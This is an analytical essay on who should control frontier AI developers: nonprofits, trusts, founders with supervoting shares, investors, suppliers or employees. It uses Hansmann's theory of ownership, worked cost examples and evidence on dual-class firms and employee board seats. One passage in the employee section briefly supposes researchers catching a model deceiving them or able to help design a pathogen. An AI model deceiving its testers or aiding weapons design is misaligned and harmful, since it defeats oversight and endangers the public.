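# Who should control frontier AI developers: investors, employees, users, nonprofits or public bodies

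## Control rights, and the theory of who ends up owning firms

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the leading edge of capability. Only a few exist: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; Elon Musk's xAI; and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. Each has a chief executive who answers to a board of directors, but the labs differ in who has the right to choose that board. A nonprofit chooses OpenAI's directors, trustees with no financial stake choose most of Anthropic's, and at Meta one founder has enough votes to choose them all. Critics of these arrangements would rather give control to ordinary investors, employees, users or public bodies.

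The stakes of control are easiest to see in four decisions: dismissing the chief executive, stopping the release of a model, selling the company and rewriting its purpose. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it had to put in writing who controls the last three, because it first had to satisfy the state officials who supervise charities. The board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, and under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the nonprofit parent (now the OpenAI Foundation) alone appoints the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release, even of a model that falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to sell its material assets or to amend the clause that states its mission. At an ordinary company,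 all four decisions would fall to the stockholders, the directors they elect, or the managers those directors hire.

### Control, earnings and influence

Control rights are the power to decide what contracts and law leave open, chiefly by electing and removing directors and approving major changes such as a merger. Earnings rights are the right to the income left after the firm has paid everyone it owes under contract. The economist Richard Langlois (2026) explains in *The Corporation as an Evolved Organizational Design* that contracts are always incomplete because nobody can foresee every contingency, so some party has to keep the right to decide once the facts are in. For example, a lab's agreements with its cloud provider, staff and customers do not settle what to do when a half-trained model turns out to have an unexpected ability.

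An ordinary share carries control rights and a claim on the firm's earnings in fixed proportion. In *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006), the Yale legal scholar Henry Hansmann gives the usual reason for keeping the two together, which is that people who control a firm but have no claim on its earnings have little incentive to increase them and may run the firm badly.

The labs have nonetheless separated the two rights. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the equity when the restructuring closed and appoints every director, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and appoints none. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15% of Meta's shares but casts more than half the votes. According to the journalist Nick Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million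 shares. His other figures imply a total of about 17 billion shares, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of the equity, but they cast 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

Whether the weakened incentive is a defect depends on what one wants from a lab. The blogger jeanne-s (2026), describing how OpenAI and Anthropic govern themselves, writes that a nonprofit board can turn down money. OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit structure in 2015 partly so they could hold back a model they thought unsafe.

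Formal control, a right that its holder can enforce in law, also differs from influence, which is anything else that moves the people who hold such rights. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board still held that right when it reversed the decision within days, under pressure from investors and staff.

Influence can also work without a confrontation. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the company, reports that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they are meant to oversee. At the time of the restructuring, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman. Influence also comes from outside the company. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that frontier AI has no single centre of control, and says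 that those with leverage include big pension funds and asset managers, as well as the hospitals, banks and insurers that use the models. A hospital that refuses to deploy a model may well influence the lab that sells it, but it has no vote on who runs the lab.

Hansmann builds his theory on the formal right to control a firm. He defines an owner as whoever holds both the formal control rights and the earnings rights, however feebly they exercise control. By that definition, the phrase "separation of ownership from control" contradicts itself. People often use the phrase for large public companies, where thousands of scattered stockholders barely use their votes and the managers in effect appoint themselves. Hansmann defends his definition on the ground that the same economic considerations seem to explain both weak and strong owners. Langlois adds that the formal right matters even where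 managers hold most of the practical power. If they also had the legal rights of owners, nothing would check them when they pursued their own aims. The formal right is a sensible basis for a theory of which legal form a firm takes, but this leaves open how much power the right gives its holder when they want to use it. The events of 2023 suggest that at a lab it may not give much.

Some legal scholars deny that stockholders own a company. As Langlois describes their view, a corporation is a legal person that nobody can own, and stockholders own only their shares. Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout go further and treat the board as an impartial authority to which all contributors submit but which takes orders from none of them. Langlois disagrees, arguing that ownership means having the final say and the right to the leftover earnings. The definition matters little for deciding who should control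 a company, because someone must still appoint the board, even if it owes loyalty to no one in particular.

### Why one class of patrons usually owns the firm

Hansmann describes the firm as the common party to many contracts. His example is General Motors, which has contracts with investors, workers, steelmakers and car dealers, who deal with the company and not with one another. He calls anyone who has such a contract with the firm a patron. An AI lab's patrons are its investors and lenders, its employees, the companies that supply its computing power, and its users.

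The owners of a firm are nearly always its patrons, meaning people who lend to it, work for it, sell to it or buy from it, though in theory anyone could own it. In firms with more than a handful of owners, the owners nearly always come from one class of patrons, most often the suppliers of capital. Hansmann therefore describes the ordinary company as a capital cooperative, because it works like a farmers' cooperative whose members supply money instead of wheat. But farmers, policyholders, tenants, hardware shops and lawyers also own large firms, and a theory of ownership has to explain those firms too.

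His explanation depends on two costs. The cost of contracting is what the firm and a class of patrons lose when those patrons deal with the firm by contract instead of owning it. A firm that can take advantage of its patrons often will, and patrons who expect this protect themselves in expensive ways or stay away. If the patrons own the firm, the motive largely disappears, since the firm would be exploiting its own owners. The class most exposed to exploitation does not always own the firm, however, because ownership also has a cost. This is the cost of bearing risk, supervising managers and reaching joint decisions, and it is much lower for some classes than for others.

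The efficient owner is the class for which its own cost of ownership, plus the contracting costs of all the other classes, comes to the smallest total. Write O(j) for the cost of ownership when class j owns the firm, and C(i, j) for the cost of contracting with class i when class j owns it. The efficient owner is then the class j that minimises

O(j) + Σᵢ C(i, j)

where the sum runs over all the classes of patrons. The owners' own term, C(j, j), is small, and the simplest version of the theory sets it to zero. The second letter in C(i, j) matters: users may fare worse by contract with a lab that investors own than with one that its employees own.

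### What contracting costs

Hansmann identifies four sources of contracting cost, of which market power is the simplest. Handling crops is cheaper on a large scale, so a few big buyers once dealt with many small growers and could set the price. The growers responded by forming marketing cooperatives, which now handle a large fraction of the basic crops grown in the United States. Stock exchanges changed ownership as they lost market power. Brokers owned them while each exchange had a captive market, but when new trading technology brought competition, the exchanges began converting to investor ownership.

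Lock-in is market power that appears only after the patron has committed. Bank of America created the VISA card and licensed other banks to issue it. Those banks had to invest in a brand that another bank controlled, and they feared how it might use that control. Their resistance held back the network's growth until Bank of America sold VISA to the issuing banks. A business that has built its products around one lab's models is in a similar position, at least to the extent that it cannot switch to a rival's.

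Contracting costs more when patrons cannot check what they are getting. Early in the twentieth century, American farmers could not tell what was in a bag of fertiliser, and investor-owned manufacturers exploited this. Farmer-owned cooperatives took over much of the trade. Investor-owned firms regained it once federal disclosure rules, among other things, let buyers verify quality. Ownership is therefore one of several remedies for this contracting problem, and the case for ownership by the exposed patrons weakens where regulation solves it more cheaply.

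Hansmann's most conspicuous example of unequal information, though, involves investors. A firm that borrows all its capital on long-term contracts can gamble with the money or pay it out to its owners, leaving the lenders with the losses if it goes bankrupt. Contracts and statutes have mostly failed to prevent this, so the workable solution has been to make the suppliers of capital, or a large group of them, the owners. This matters for AI because a lab spends enormous sums on chips and training before anyone knows whether the resulting model will sell, and its investors can check very little of what happens in between.

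The last source is the risk that long-term contracts themselves create. A whole-life insurance policy may run for decades, and its real value to both sides depends on inflation and death rates that nobody can predict, so the policy becomes a bet between insurer and insured. In a mutual company, the policyholders own the insurer, so they recover as owners what they lose as customers.

### What ownership costs

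Owners bear a firm's losses in bad years. Investors in a large company with tradable shares can do this easily, because each can hold a small piece of many firms. Hansmann nevertheless doubts that the ability to bear risk has much effect on who owns firms. Family farms still grow most of the staple grains in the United States, although they need a lot of capital, often depend on a single crop and sell into highly unstable markets. Large corporations could bear those risks far more easily, but they have not taken over a noticeable share of this farming.

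Owners also have to supervise managers, who know more than the owners do and have their own interests. Patrons who deal with the firm every day are well placed to do this, so employees should be better supervisors than scattered stockholders. Yet employees rarely own large firms, and Hansmann infers that the ability to supervise does not decide who owns a firm either.

He gives the most weight to the remaining cost, that of making decisions jointly. Some of it comes from the process, because owners have to inform themselves, argue, and build coalitions that later fall apart. The rest comes from bad outcomes. A majority vote reflects the preference of the owner in the middle, regardless of how strongly the others feel. Suppose a proposal would gain 51 owners a dollar each and cost the other 49 ten dollars each. It would pass, leaving the owners as a group 439 dollars poorer. Owners who are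 better informed or who control the agenda can also sway decisions in their own favor.

Both kinds of cost grow as the owners' interests diverge, and this is why similar interests within a class matter so much in the theory. If every owner wants the same thing, it hardly matters who votes or how. Hansmann finds firms going to great lengths to arrange this:

- Marketing cooperatives typically handle a single crop, and give up the safety of diversification so that every member wants the same thing from the firm.
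- Companies with many investors give them identical shares.
- Leading law firms once divided profits among partners strictly by age, which gave nobody a financial reason to work harder but left little to quarrel about.
- Fast-food outlets rarely own their parent company, probably because a chain must be ready to expel a member with dirty kitchens, and co-owners who expect equal treatment find that very hard to do to one another.

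Two or three owners who differ widely can still bargain their way to agreement, but mixed ownership is rare with more owners than that. The theory relies most on this part, which is also the least measured. Hansmann acknowledges that it rests on casual observation rather than systematic data, and that he cannot say whether the process or the bad outcomes account for most of the cost.

It is still a useful test for comparing the candidates to control a lab. Users look like the most divided class, since a student, a bank and an army may all use the same model for very different purposes. Investors look like the most united, because most of them want their shares to rise in value. Labs are unusual, though, because some of their investors also do business with them. The holders of Anthropic's non-voting shares are mainly what its filing calls strategic business partners, including Amazon and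 Google. A company that sells computing power to a lab gains when the lab spends more on computing, even if the spending is unwise, while a pension fund does not. Whatever the reason for keeping such partners out of the vote, doing so makes the interests of the remaining investors more alike.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab has three classes of patrons. The numbers are invented, and only their relative size matters. Dealing by contract costs 9 for investors, 4 for employees and 5 for users. Ownership would cost investors 3, employees 8 and users 12. The users' ownership cost is high because they are numerous and divided. Assume for now that each class's contracting cost is the same no matter which other class owns the lab.

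| Owner | Cost of ownership | Contracting costs of the other classes | Total | Total if users' contracting cost rises to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 3 | 4 + 5 | 12 | 27 |
| Employees | 8 | 9 + 5 | 22 | 37 |
| Users | 12 | 9 + 4 | 25 | 25 |

Investors are at first the efficient owners by a wide margin. If users then become locked in, or can no longer judge what they are buying, their contracting cost rises, say from 5 to 20. The totals for investor and employee ownership each rise by 15. The total for user ownership stays at 25, because users who own the lab do not bear that cost, and it is now the lowest of the three.

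The efficient owner switches from investors to users when users' contracting cost passes 18. Under the simplifying assumption, the efficient owner is the class whose contracting cost exceeds its cost of ownership by the most. For investors the difference is 9 − 3 = 6. Users' cost of ownership is 12, so they overtake investors once their contracting cost exceeds 12 + 6. A class can therefore be badly exposed and still not be the efficient owner, because putting it in charge may cost too much.

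Dropping the assumption can change the answer again. Suppose users lose 20 when investors own the lab but only 5 when employees do, perhaps because the staff care more about treating users fairly. Employee ownership then costs 8 + 9 + 5 = 22, less than either alternative, even though employees have the least to lose from dealing with the lab by contract. Several arguments for unusual controllers likewise recommend one group because of how it would treat another.

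### Two limits

Hansmann's theory explains which forms of ownership survive, but a form can survive without being just. He argues that the patterns we observe should be roughly efficient if ownership can pass easily from one class to another and if law, tax and regulation don't strongly favor any form. Efficient here means the lowest total cost to the patrons, however that cost is divided among them. The labs also meet his conditions poorly. They are few and young, so competition has had little time to eliminate bad arrangements, and OpenAI needed nearly a year of talks with two attorneys general before it could change its structure. The fact that founders control several labs today is therefore weak evidence that founder control is efficient, and it doesn't show that such control is fair.

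The sum is also limited because it covers only patrons, so it leaves out anyone who has no contract with the lab. That omission is harmless for a hardware wholesaler. But Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its own share filing, and most of humanity has no contract with Anthropic. An arrangement could minimise total costs for investors, employees and users while all three passed a much larger cost on to everyone else.

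The theory can easily be extended to include outsiders' losses. If outsiders in the first version of the example lose 30 whoever owns the lab, every total rises by 30 and investors remain the efficient owners. If outsiders lose 30 under investors but only 10 under users, the total is 42 under investor ownership and 35 under user ownership, so users become the efficient owners. The choice of owner then depends on whether a different controller would change how the lab treats outsiders, which the theory cannot determine.

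### The legal forms and the present controllers

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it in the long run (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). PBC status changes what directors must consider, but does not by itself change who elects them.

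A nonprofit may earn surpluses but may not distribute them to the people who control it, so in Hansmann's sense it has no owners. In a trust, trustees hold property for a purpose or for the benefit of others. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share, which carries no right to earnings but lets the trustees elect a majority of the board.

A company can issue classes of shares with different votes or different claims on earnings. In dual-class companies, founders usually keep the shares with extra votes and sell most of the equity to others. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

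Most of the companies behind the leading labs now have public stockholders, but those stockholders did not gain control of Alphabet, SpaceX or Anthropic. Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, asked its stockholders to elect ten directors in June 2026, according to its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public the same month with a dual-class structure that gives Musk "significant voting power", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic went public in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

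| Lab | Who controls it, December 2026 | Kind of controller |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust for most board seats; the seven co-founders for most other stockholder votes | Trustees without a financial stake, and founders |
| Google DeepMind | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Founders of the parent company |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Founder |
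| xAI | Elon Musk | Founder |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Founder |

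## The case for investors, with or without founder control

Ordinary investors control most large companies but none of the leading labs. The case for letting them control labs too starts with how much money a lab needs. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 (Luis Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026). By October, it had $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, 2026). By November, its commitments of every kind totaled roughly $900 billion, with about $70.7 billion due within a year (Nicholas Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

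Some of this money pays for things that a creditor can take back. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged a $35 billion vehicle that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Forkast reports that the chip company Broadcom will cover most of the lenders if Anthropic stops paying or the chips lose too much of their value. Lenders with that protection have little need for a vote. But a creditor can repossess almost nothing from a training run that produces a disappointing model or from years of researchers' salaries. Whoever paid for those depends on what the managers do next. When Anthropic offered $4.6 billion of notes without Broadcom's guarantee, it resisted showing lenders detailed accounts, and some declined to lend, according to Semafor. Hansmann's remedy is to give the people who supply such capital control of the firm, so that nobody else can gamble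 with their money.

Investors also do well on much of the other half of the test, the burdens of ownership. They can bear risk easily, because a pension fund can put a thousandth of its money into a lab, whereas employees who owned the lab could lose their jobs and their savings together. They can also agree easily, since most of them want a higher share price, which they can check every day if the company is public. A board that answers to them can judge whether the chief executive is doing well without first settling what would be good for humanity.

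Investors' weak point is supervision. Hansmann notes that scattered stockholders benefit from the information that markets produce, but they can't necessarily tell from it where in the firm the problem lies. They couldn't tell from a fall in a lab's share price, for example, that engineers had skipped a safety test.

Even poor supervision by investors may be better than none. Hansmann points out that a nonprofit can carry on indefinitely while earning nothing on its capital. Its managers don't bear the loss of what that capital could have earned elsewhere. If they waste it, no owner loses money, so nobody has a strong financial reason to remove them. Trustees who turn down a profitable release may be protecting the public or their own comfort, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which, but investors would at least have a reason to find out.

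### Losses that owners do not bear

All of this assumes that a lab's share price is a good measure of how well its managers run it. But the price reflects only the losses that reach shareholders, and limited liability caps those at what they paid for their shares, however much damage the company does.

Suppose a lab worth $500 billion is deciding whether to release a model. The release has a 99% chance of adding $10 billion to the lab's value and a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $2 trillion of damage to other people. After an accident, the lab would have to pay out its entire value, and the victims would still have $1.5 trillion of unpaid losses.

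| | Expected value, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Gain if the release goes well (99% of 10) | +9.9 |
| Loss of the lab (1% of 500) | −5.0 |
| **Owners' total** | **+4.9** |
| Victims' unpaid losses (1% of 1,500) | −15.0 |
| **Everyone's total** | **−10.1** |

The owners should favour the release, although it makes the world poorer on average. This conflict between the owners' interests and the public's shrinks as the lab becomes more valuable. If the lab were worth $1 trillion, its owners would expect to lose $10 billion from an accident, slightly more than they expect to gain, and they should refuse. Limited liability is therefore most dangerous at a lab whose owners have little to lose. This assumes that courts could trace the damage to the lab and would make it pay. Otherwise, the owners of even a very valuable lab would have little to fear.

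Hansmann explains that limited liability makes shares easy to trade, because a company's creditworthiness no longer depends on how rich its shareholders are. Creditors who dislike the risk can charge more or refuse to lend, but the victims of an AI accident never get to negotiate. Partnerships do not offer limited liability, yet they were the main form of business in Europe from the Middle Ages until the late nineteenth century. Partners in a lab would probably be more careful than stockholders, but it is hard to imagine them raising $100 billion from strangers.

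Limited liability would also protect employees or users who owned a lab through a company, so it is not by itself a reason to prefer them to investors. The comparison depends on how much of the gain each class would collect and how much of the damage it would suffer in other ways.

### Shareholders who own a bit of everything

Large pension funds and index funds hold shares in nearly every listed company, so an accident that shut down banks and airlines would also cause them large losses in the rest of their portfolios. Limited liability does not protect them from those losses.

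Suppose a fund owns the same small fraction of the lab in the example and of every other listed company. The release gains the lab's owners $4.9 billion and leaves victims with $15 billion in unpaid losses, so the fund should oppose it if more than about a third of those losses fall on listed companies. The fund also gains little when one lab takes business from another, since it owns shares in both or in their parent companies. If such funds controlled the labs, the labs might well be under less pressure to race, but users might pay higher prices for the same reason.

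I don't think this reply goes far enough to rescue the case for investors where it matters most.

The value of a diversified fund doesn't reflect most of what people stand to lose. A death affects it only through lost work and spending. Nobody can price the loss of a working democracy, and some companies might prosper under the regime that replaced it. A few harms would even raise the fund's value. If AI pushed wages down, for example, profits would probably rise, and the fund owns a share of those profits. Extinction would kill the shareholders too, so they have a reason to prevent it, but they might underrate the risk, and diversification doesn't correct that.

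The reply also describes shareholders who do not have the votes. Founders control several labs and keep much of their wealth in one company. Venture capital funds and employees with stock also hold concentrated stakes. Index funds charge very low fees, so even if they had the votes to change a lab's release decisions, they would have very little money to study those decisions.

### Founders with extra votes

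Investors have recently given labs large sums without getting control in return. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, raised more than $85 billion in June 2026. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in November through its public offering and a private sale of shares to seven technology companies, according to Zinner. In its filing, quoted by Lichtenberg, Anthropic had warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes.

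This counts against the claim that capital on this scale requires control. Buyers may have felt safe because the founders also own a lot of stock and want its price to rise. They may also have been caught up in a boom. One SpaceX investor told Bloomberg they were "willing to overpay for it just to say I'm part of the thing". *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) uses this remark to argue that some shareholders care about a founder's vision as well as money. If many do, investors are less united than the theory assumes.

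The mechanism is simple. At both Meta and SpaceX, the founder holds shares with ten votes each, while the public's shares carry one. If a founder owns a fraction s of the company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder's part of the vote is

10s / (10s + 1 − s)

This exceeds one half once s is above one eleventh, or about 9%, so Mark Zuckerberg can control Meta with less than 15% of its shares. Elon Musk owns about 42% of the earnings rights in SpaceX, which would give him 88% of the votes under the formula. His actual share is a little lower, at least partly because other insiders also hold ten-vote shares. AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) reports that he has more than 82% of the votes and is chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman. The board is responsible for supervising Musk, but he has enough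 votes to replace its members.

The argument for accepting founder control is that it lets a company pursue projects that take longer to succeed. Adams and Ferreira describe a model by Chemmanur and Jiao in which a founder chooses between a project that shows its quality quickly and a more valuable one that looks bad at first. With equal votes, poor early results may set off a fight for control, so the founder picks the quick project. Extra votes remove that fear, but they also let an untalented founder get away with little effort. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, gives examples of both effects. Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders used extra votes to fund decade-long investments that succeeded, while founders elsewhere used them to stay on after failing.

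A founder with enough extra votes could be patient and hold back a risky AI model through several bad quarters. Those votes would also let the founder release it over the objections of every other shareholder. Musk, who lacks extra votes at Tesla, has directly linked control to AI, saying he did not "feel comfortable building a robot army here and then being ousted".

The evidence that founder control entrenches chief executives is weaker than critics might expect. Adams and Ferreira studied American listings from 2000 to 2025 and found no sign that chief executives stay longer at companies whose shares carry unequal votes. They also review a study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman, who matched 79 such companies with similar ones that had equal votes. Boards replaced chief executives, or the executives resigned, at almost the same yearly rate in both groups, 7.0% with unequal votes and 7.6%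 with equal votes.

But at most companies with unequal votes, the chief executive has far less voting power than at Meta or SpaceX. In an older sample that Adams and Ferreira also review, the chief executive held less than a tenth of the votes at nearly 60% of such companies. A board can dismiss such an executive much as it could at any other company. Aran and colleagues found no link between turnover and the chief executive's voting power, though 79 companies are too few to rule one out.

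The time since a company listed seems to matter more. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste paired companies that had unequal votes with similar companies that had equal votes. Relative to their assets, the companies with unequal votes were worth about 14% more at the end of the year they listed, but less from the seventh year on. Their insiders sold shares but kept their votes, and the insiders' average stake fell from 44% to 34% over eight years. Results like these support a sunset clause, which ends the extra votes after a set time. Zuckerberg still has extra votes at Meta, which went public in 2012.

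### What the returns can and cannot show

Founders who keep extra votes can also cite returns. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. He also calculates how companies that listed from 1980 to 2024 performed over their first three years, or until the end of 2025 for the most recent ones.

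| Type of company | Companies | Average return | Compared with similar companies, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, several share classes | 309 | 42.7% | +18.6 |
| Technology, one share class | 3,025 | 19.7% | −2.4 |
| Other, several share classes | 615 | 22.9% | −12.1 |
| Other, one share class | 5,304 | 17.0% | −13.8 |

The gap among technology companies is large, at 21 points in the last column, but it does not show that founder control causes better results, because the two groups listed at different times. Ritter's yearly counts imply that 48% of the technology companies with several share classes went public between 2015 and 2024, against 7% of those with one class. About a fifth of the single-class companies listed in 1999 or 2000, around the peak of the dot-com bubble. Ritter compares each company with others of similar size and valuation, but this does not remove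 the effect of a crash that hit technology hardest. Timing may also have hurt the companies with several classes, since 56 of the 309 listed in 2021, shortly before another fall in technology shares.

Strong companies are also better placed to get unequal votes. Aggarwal, Eldar, Hochberg and colleagues find in *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021) that founders are more likely to keep control when private money is plentiful and they can bargain harder. Younger companies with more valuable patents are more likely to have founder control. Some of the higher returns may therefore come from whatever made those companies attractive.

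A company with several share classes is not necessarily controlled by its founder. When Intel listed its subsidiary Mobileye in 2022, Intel kept roughly 99% of the votes. Outside technology, the gap in returns is less than two points, though the argument from patience implies a smaller effect there. Ritter measures what shareholders earned after the first day of trading, and a company could do very well by that measure while harming people who own none of its shares.

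### Investors who also sell to the lab

Investors and founders with large stakes at least share an interest in the lab's profits. Investors that also supply the lab have a second interest, in selling to it. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI but appoints none of its directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, however, the two companies announced that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also kept rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, though it gave up its right of first refusal to supply new computing power. A new OpenAI board would inherit those contracts.

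Anthropic has more suppliers of this kind. Rijo reports that it owes at least $269 billion for computing to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also resell its models. It will spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). After the November listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google held 13.4%, according to Zinner's account of the final prospectus. Their non-voting shares have the same claim on earnings as the public's shares and generally convert into voting stock if sold to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

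Contracts also limit how much of Anthropic these suppliers may own. Fortune (2026) reports a 15% cap for Google. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports a 12% cap for Amazon in the contracts that Anthropic published with its filing. Amazon's reported stake is larger, so the cap presumably has exceptions or uses a different measure. A cap on shares does not limit how much Anthropic may buy from a supplier or borrow from it.

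Funding that depends on revenue can affect a lab's decisions without any vote. In April 2026 Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, with $10 billion at once and the rest dependent on milestones. The published contracts let Google tie that $30 billion to revenue targets, which Anthropic has blacked out. If Anthropic's managers delayed a model for more safety tests and missed a target as a result, they would lose access to some of Google's money as well as the sales, even if nobody at Google had asked them to hurry. Google also owns a rival lab, so its interests may differ from those of Anthropic's other shareholders in ways that are hard to predict. However, Google's influence through this funding has shrunk. By November $20 billion of the conditional money remained, and Google's purchase of about $10 billion of shares at the listing halved that.

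Broadcom's position is the most complicated. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom, and under an agreement from March 2026 it can pay the quarterly fees with up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash, which would make Broadcom its lender as well as its lessor. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "breach period" under the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. Broadcom also guarantees much of the debt on the leased Google chips, and in November it bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock.

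Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Outsiders would struggle to find out whether one had. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 ties between Anthropic and those partners, only four of which both sides named. Anthropic still has some protection, because its suppliers compete with one another and would not want to lose so large a customer.

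The lab would depend just as much on its suppliers' chips and credit if the suppliers had no votes and employees or trustees held them all.

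## The case for employees

Employees are usually the first to see what a new model can do. Researchers testing it may catch it deceiving them, or find that it can help someone design a pathogen, well before an investor or director hears about it. If employees controlled the lab, they could act on what they saw without first persuading a board. They are also hard to replace, because few people know how to train a frontier model and rival labs compete for those who do.

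Employees may also be more committed to a lab's mission than investors are. *Shared Code*, the Collective Intelligence Project's set of proposals for democratising AI companies, says that lab employees are usually driven by a mission to build technology that can transform the world. That mission does not necessarily make them cautious, since someone who joined a lab to transform the world may be as eager as an investor to release a model.

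### Why lawyers own their firms

Hansmann describes two ways a firm can exploit its employees. First, over the years they learn its procedures, people and clients, and much of that knowledge is useless elsewhere. Second, the firm learns how good they are while other employers cannot tell, so it can pay them less than they are worth.

Neither problem looks severe at a lab, since a researcher who can train large models is useful to every rival. Lawyers are also fairly mobile, yet they own their firms. Hansmann thinks senior employees of large manufacturers are probably more exposed to these problems than lawyers are, yet they almost never own the companies they work for. He explains this by arguing that lawyers can share ownership unusually easily. Partners do similar work and have similar talents and rank, so they can agree on decisions. Their firm also needs little capital, so they can supply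 it themselves.

Hansmann considers two other explanations. One is that ownership makes people work harder, but in a firm with 1,000 equal worker-owners, someone who brings in another $100,000 gets only $100 of it. The economists Levin and Tadelis suggest another, that partnerships reassure clients who cannot judge legal advice. Partners who share profits have a reason to admit only very productive colleagues, because a weak one reduces everyone's share. This would be an attractive argument for staff-owned labs, since the public can't easily judge an AI model either. Hansmann replies that partners might count skill at exploiting ignorant clients as productivity.

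The law also helps sustain some partnerships. American lawyers may practise only in firms that lawyers own. Congress lifted similar restrictions on doctors in 1973, and many doctors then left partnerships. Investment banks have also moved towards investor ownership, and Hansmann suggests that one reason is their growing need for capital.

### How far a lab resembles a partnership

The comparison fails most clearly on capital, because no group of employees could cover Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments. A staff-owned lab would have to borrow most of its money from people with no say in how it was spent, a problem that investor ownership solves.

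Lab employees also do very different jobs. If a lab delays a release by three months, a safety researcher gets more time for tests, while a salesperson may lose a contract. Hansmann finds that employee-owned firms generally belong to one class of workers, such as the drivers of a bus company. A lab could imitate them by giving votes only to researchers. The Collective Intelligence Project instead recommends a system that includes everyone from elite engineers to support staff. That would bring in more points of view, but on Hansmann's evidence it would also make decisions harder to reach.

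Partnerships often avoid quarrels over money by paying their members equally or by a simple formula. Anthropic has a similar policy of pay parity among its seven founders, according to Gerut (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. Wealth is much less equal among the rest of the staff. The average employee was set to be worth over $40 million when Anthropic went public, and at least 400 early hires $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. Someone hired a month before the IPO would have had far less at stake.

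Employee-owners would also have their savings and wages tied to one company. Lab employees have sold billions of dollars of stock when they had the chance, which suggests that many would rather not carry so much risk.

Worker ownership can also make a firm fragile. Morley's *Why Law Firms Collapse* reviews 37 large law firms that have collapsed since 1988. Partners are paid a share of the profits, so when a successful partner leaves and takes clients along, the remaining partners earn less. More partners then leave, which cuts the others' pay again. Some of the firms were still profitable when they dissolved. American law firms can do little to stop these departures, because professional rules forbid them from restricting partners' ability to leave.

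A staff-owned lab in San Francisco would have a similar problem, since California does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. The problem would be smaller if the staff drew salaries and held shares they could sell to others but not back to the company. The chips and the trained model would also stay behind when a researcher left.

### Employee seats on the board

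Employees can have some control without owning the firm. In Germany, they elect part of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the executives. They elect a third of its members at companies with 501 to 2,000 employees and half at most larger ones, where the chair, who generally represents shareholders, can break ties.

In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2020), Jäger, Schoefer and Heining used a change in the law to measure the effect of these seats. Until August 1994, even small stock corporations had to give workers a third of the board. Parliament abolished the requirement for new stock corporations with up to 500 employees, but kept it for existing ones. Companies founded shortly before and after the cutoff should otherwise be similar, so the economists compared stock corporations founded in the two years before it with those founded in the two years after. As a check, they made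 the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

Companies with worker directors paid 0.4% to 2.3% more, depending on the method, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The main comparison rules out an effect on pay above 4%. These companies also had roughly 56% to 80% more fixed assets per worker, although the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be close to zero. Some economists had predicted that investors would put less money into companies that workers partly controlled.

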